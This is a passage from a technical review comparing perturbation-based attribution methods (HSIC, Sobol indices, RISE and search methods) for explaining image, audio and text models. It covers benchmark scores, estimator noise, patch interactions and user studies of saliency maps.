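The paper supports this with a grid search on MobileNetV2. As the HSIC grid grew from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The index was the same throughout, so patch size alone shifted insertion by 0.06. That is more than the gap on this network between HSIC with 764 masks (0.381) and the Sobol method (0.331), which usually uses an 11 by 11 grid. Much of HSIC's lead over Sobol on insertion may therefore come from its larger patches. Patch size cannot explain HSIC's lead on deletion, because the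 finer grid should have helped Sobol there.

The shape of the maps cannot explain everything, though. The same paper also used HSIC to explain the detections of YOLOv4, a network that draws a box round each object and names it. The score to explain combined box overlap, similarity of class probabilities and the network's confidence that the box held an object. On 1,000 photographs, HSIC with 764 masks was competitive with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, though each of those used 5,000 masks.

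| Method | Seconds per image | Insertion | Deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 34 | 0.658 | 0.088 | 0.568 |
| Kernel SHAP | 192 | 0.646 | 0.070 | 0.476 |
| D-RISE | 155 | 0.634 | 0.074 | 0.442 |

Here HSIC had the worst deletion score and the best insertion score, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet. HSIC did explain one mistake that the other methods did not. YOLOv4 had labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner of the photograph.

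The sign might also explain part of RISE's lead on insertion, but the evidence is mixed. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues' signed variant did worse than the unsigned one, with 0.258 against 0.370 on insertion and 0.145 against 0.121 on deletion. However, the signed variant takes each sign from a single run with one small patch hidden. If the network is confident about the intact photograph, hiding the patch may hardly change the score, and the sign is then close to random. The difference a − b would give a sign averaged over all the masks without extra runs of the network.

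The baseline colour matters too, because a black square hides very little of a black cat and may look like an object on a white wall. Both papers prefer the deletion test because it starts near the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from a blank image. However, the masks in both methods hide about half the image on average, so the maps themselves describe how the network behaves on heavily altered images. The usual tests cannot detect this problem because they hide pixels the same way the masks do.

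*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) explains the words that multimodal language models generate about an image. It limits both tests to the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the image because large masks and unnatural baselines dominate the scores beyond that. This seems a sensible precaution for image classifiers too.

The pointing game, a test that needs no baseline, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew round the object. For ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, Fel and colleagues report 89.6% for total Sobol indices, 86.4% for RISE and 90.4% for the white-box method Grad-CAM. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.6%, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. The test also assumes that the network relies on the object people marked, so it penalises a map that correctly shows the network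 using the background.

### Where the speed comes from

Assuming RISE used its recommended 8,000 masks and the Sobol method its usual 3,936 runs, every method in the ImageNet table except Grad-CAM++ took 1.1 to 1.3 milliseconds per run. HSIC was faster overall because it needed only 764 masks.

Part of the answer, as the earlier run counts showed, is that HSIC scores patches one at a time while the Sobol method estimates total indices. But the same 764 masks would also give first-order Sobol indices. The square root of a first-order index would have a standard error of about 1/√764, or 0.036, so a patch with an index of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, would be nearly three standard errors above an unused one.

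Fel and colleagues tested first-order indices and got much worse deletion scores than with total indices, 0.170 against 0.121 on ResNet50. The gaps on three other networks were smaller but in the same direction. They conclude that modelling interactions is critical. However, they estimated the first-order indices from the 32 rows of the pick-freeze design, which suits total indices far better. Suppose a patch has a total index of 0.02 and the scores are roughly normally distributed. The estimate of its total index is then off by about 0.005, while the estimate of its first-order index, which cannot exceed 0.02, is off by about 0.05, even after removing the error that all patches share. A map with that much noise would score badly even if the patches did not interact.

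They also argue that interactions matter because RISE beats Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time. But Occlusion's deletion score on ResNet50 was 0.350, worse than the 0.235 from removing pixels in random order. Missing interactions would not make a method worse than chance, but a reversed ranking would. The paper describes Occlusion as assigning each patch the score that remains after hiding it, which is consistent with a reversed ranking.

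HSIC scores each patch individually and still had better deletion results than the total Sobol indices, which is evidence against the need for total indices. Its advantage could come from the Gaussian output kernel, the binary masks, the larger patches or the lower noise. Recomputing the maps from the same 764 runs with a linear output kernel, which gives the first-order Sobol ranking, would isolate the effect of the kernel. *Making Sense of Dependence* does not include this test in its main text or appendices.

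The choice of output kernel may not matter much. If the masked photographs almost always score close to 0 or 1, the output has nearly only two values, and every kernel gives nearly the same ranking of patches. The choice would matter for a patch that changes the spread of the scores but not their mean, such as one that raises the score when the cat's face is visible and lowers it when the face is hidden.

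The paper also supports HSIC's efficiency by testing how quickly its maps converge. It computed HSIC, Sobol and RISE maps for 100 photographs from 13,000 runs, then measured how closely maps from fewer runs matched them in rank order. HSIC approached its final map much faster than the other two. In a similar test by Fel and colleagues, the rank correlation between maps from 1,000 runs and maps from 10,000 runs was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE.

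These tests compare each method with itself, so they measure stability, not accuracy. Stability still matters because two users who explain the same prediction should get the same map. Deletion scores can also level off early. The Sobol method scored 0.151 with 492 runs, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with its usual 3,936, so half as many runs would have done almost as well.

### Pairs of patches

A network may need two patches together, such as both sides of an animal's face. Total Sobol indices include such interactions but do not show which patches are involved. With the ANOVA kernel for binary inputs, an analyst can compute the interaction of any two patches by subtracting the HSIC of each patch from the HSIC of the pair. The runs already made are enough to do this for all 1,176 pairs in a 7 by 7 grid.

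*Making Sense of Dependence* shows why the choice of kernel matters, using a function that works like the staircase lamp with an added master switch. The lamp is lit when the master switch is on and the other two switches are in different positions. With Gaussian kernels on the inputs and 10,000 draws, HSIC was 0.0136 for the master switch paired with either of the others, but 0.0029 for the two staircase switches. Subtracting each switch's separate effect gave negative interactions for the pairs that included the master switch. With Sobolev kernels, only the pair of staircase switches had a clear interaction.

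The paper shows four example photographs, chosen for their strong interactions. The table gives the largest single-patch score and the largest pair score for each. HSIC with these kernels cannot exceed 0.25, so the published scores must include some scaling factor, but they can still be compared with each other. This input kernel halves the MMD term of a single patch and quarters that of a pair, and the last two columns undo these reductions.

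| Photograph | Strongest patch, HSIC | Strongest pair, HSIC | Strongest patch, MMD scale | Strongest pair, MMD scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 40.6 | 19.6 | 81 | 78 |
| Skiers | 11.4 | 6.6 | 23 | 26 |
| Puma | 8.2 | 9.2 | 16 | 37 |
| Roof | 18.8 | 6.3 | 38 | 25 |

For the puma, the paper concludes that the left and right whiskers together matter slightly more than the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead. Without the discount, the interaction is more than twice as large as that patch's effect. For the snake, the interaction is half as strong as the best patch with the discount and almost equal to it without.

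The paper reports that total HSIC indices had no significant advantage over single-patch scores. This may be due more to the estimator than to the network. With 49 binary patches, the similarity of a mask to itself is 1.5⁴⁹, or over 400 million, while the average similarity of two independent masks is 1. If the paper also used its plain estimate for the total indices, the comparisons of each run with itself would dominate the estimate and give every patch a total index close to one third.

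### Newer networks and equal budgets

The main tests in 2022 used convolutional networks, but most of the strong vision models since then are transformers, which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared HSIC with RISE on convolutional networks, transformers and a third design, Mamba networks. The comparison used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model and gave both methods the same 500 runs. The last column shows the paper's own method, LIMA, which starts from a blank image and searches step by step for the region that helps most.

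| Model | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.087 | 0.110 | 0.445 | 0.492 | 0.654 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.525 | 0.618 | 0.741 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 0.359 | 0.334 | 0.553 | 0.566 | 0.763 |
| CLIP ViT-L (transformer, trained on images with text) | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.440 | 0.535 | 0.744 |
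| Vision Mamba | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.487 | 0.535 | 0.696 |

With equal budgets, HSIC is no longer faster than RISE, and each took about 0.9 seconds per photograph on ResNet-101. RISE had the better insertion score on all nine models that Chen and colleagues tested on ImageNet. HSIC had the better deletion score on five and RISE on four. HSIC's largest deletion lead was on ResNet-101, a close relative of the network behind the 2022 results, and its lead on the transformers was small or absent.

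Chen and colleagues also looked for the regions that support the correct class in misclassified photographs. RISE and HSIC both did badly, but HSIC fell further behind on two of the three models. For CLIP ViT-L, the insertion score was 0.183 for RISE and 0.106 for HSIC. HSIC's lack of a sign should matter most here, because a misclassified photograph often contains something that pulls the network towards the wrong class. HSIC ranks such a region as important, and the insertion test then reveals it early.

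LIMA had by far the best insertion scores, but it optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. It also needs up to 1,660 runs, which took 5 seconds per photograph on ResNet-101 and 199 seconds on the slowest model. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why searching beats averaging on insertion. A region that helps a lot on average may add nothing once a similar region is visible, and another may help only in combination with others. Gu and colleagues describe the faithfulness of random-mask methods, including HSIC, as only moderate.

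This is a fair criticism of using HSIC or Sobol maps to find the smallest set of regions that supports a prediction. It does not apply to what the indices measure, which is how much each region affects the score when the others vary. Two redundant patches can both be influential in that sense, just as two correlated inputs can each predict the output.

A search also suits users who want to correct a model's mistake. When a multimodal language model wrongly reported an object in a picture, Gu and colleagues searched for a small set of regions that would lead the model to the right answer if it saw only those regions. This corrected 94% of the cases for one model and 96% for another. On this task, they compared their method with gradient-based and other search methods, but not with Sobol or HSIC.

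*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) adapted HSIC as a baseline for Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a text description. A search method again gave the best results overall.

### Sound and text

Of these later comparisons, only Chen and colleagues' test on sound recordings includes both Sobol and HSIC. They cut each recording's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, into patches and explained the predictions of two models, ImageBind and LanguageBind.

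| Method | Runs | ImageBind, deletion | ImageBind, insertion | LanguageBind, deletion | LanguageBind, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol indices | 2,112 | 0.088 | 0.143 | 0.096 | 0.224 |
| HSIC | 500 | 0.089 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.227 |
| RISE | 500 | 0.078 | 0.195 | 0.080 | 0.288 |

Sobol and HSIC had almost the same scores, and HSIC needed a quarter of the runs and a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that HSIC is more efficient than total Sobol indices on this data. But RISE, with the same 500 runs, did better than both on every measure.

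For text, the analyst can hide words instead of patches. Fel and colleagues removed each word with probability one half to explain how two networks classified film reviews as positive or negative. They then deleted up to 20 words per review in order of importance and scored each method, with lower scores being better. On BERT, a transformer for text, the signed Sobol indices scored 0.598, the unsigned total indices 0.662, and the gradient-based methods between 0.682 and 0.689.

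Removing one word at a time scored better still, at 0.531. Fel and colleagues attribute the gap to the Sobol masks, which often removed the words that decided the prediction. When they changed the masks to remove only 5% of the words, the signed Sobol score improved to 0.527. The choice of masks mattered more here than whether words were removed singly or together.

The tests are also unreliable for text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which studied the language models Llama and Mistral, found that its own method did slightly worse on insertion because its heat maps were dense. When many words have similar scores, a little noise changes their order. *Making Sense of Dependence* had attributed better insertion scores on ImageNet to spread-out maps, so such maps can raise insertion scores for images but lower them for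 text.

### Whether the maps help people

*HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 existing attribution methods on ten networks and found that none was reliable on every type of vision transformer. In the pointing game, RISE scored between 0.68 and 0.92 depending on the network. The objects in the photographs were large and centred, so the game hardly separated good maps from mediocre ones. Faithfulness Correlation, the measure researchers most often cite in support of a method, did not separate them at all, because its scores varied less between methods than from one photograph to the next.

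The choice between RISE and HSIC may matter little to a user who only looks at the brightest spot on the map. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked people to click on the region they thought a vision model was using, and scored the clicks against RISE maps. As a check, it scored the peak of each HSIC map in the same way. The peaks fell in regions that RISE also rated highly, with median scores from 0.89 to 0.95 out of 1.

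When they scored the human clicks against HSIC maps instead, the ranking of the six models stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71. With only six models, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the choice of map could still have affected the ranking.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a later doctoral thesis by the Sobol method's first author, reports that in tests with users, attribution maps were enough to reveal a model's biases in simple cases but did little to help people understand models in complex ones. One explanation the thesis pursues is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence the model's output but not what the model detects in them.
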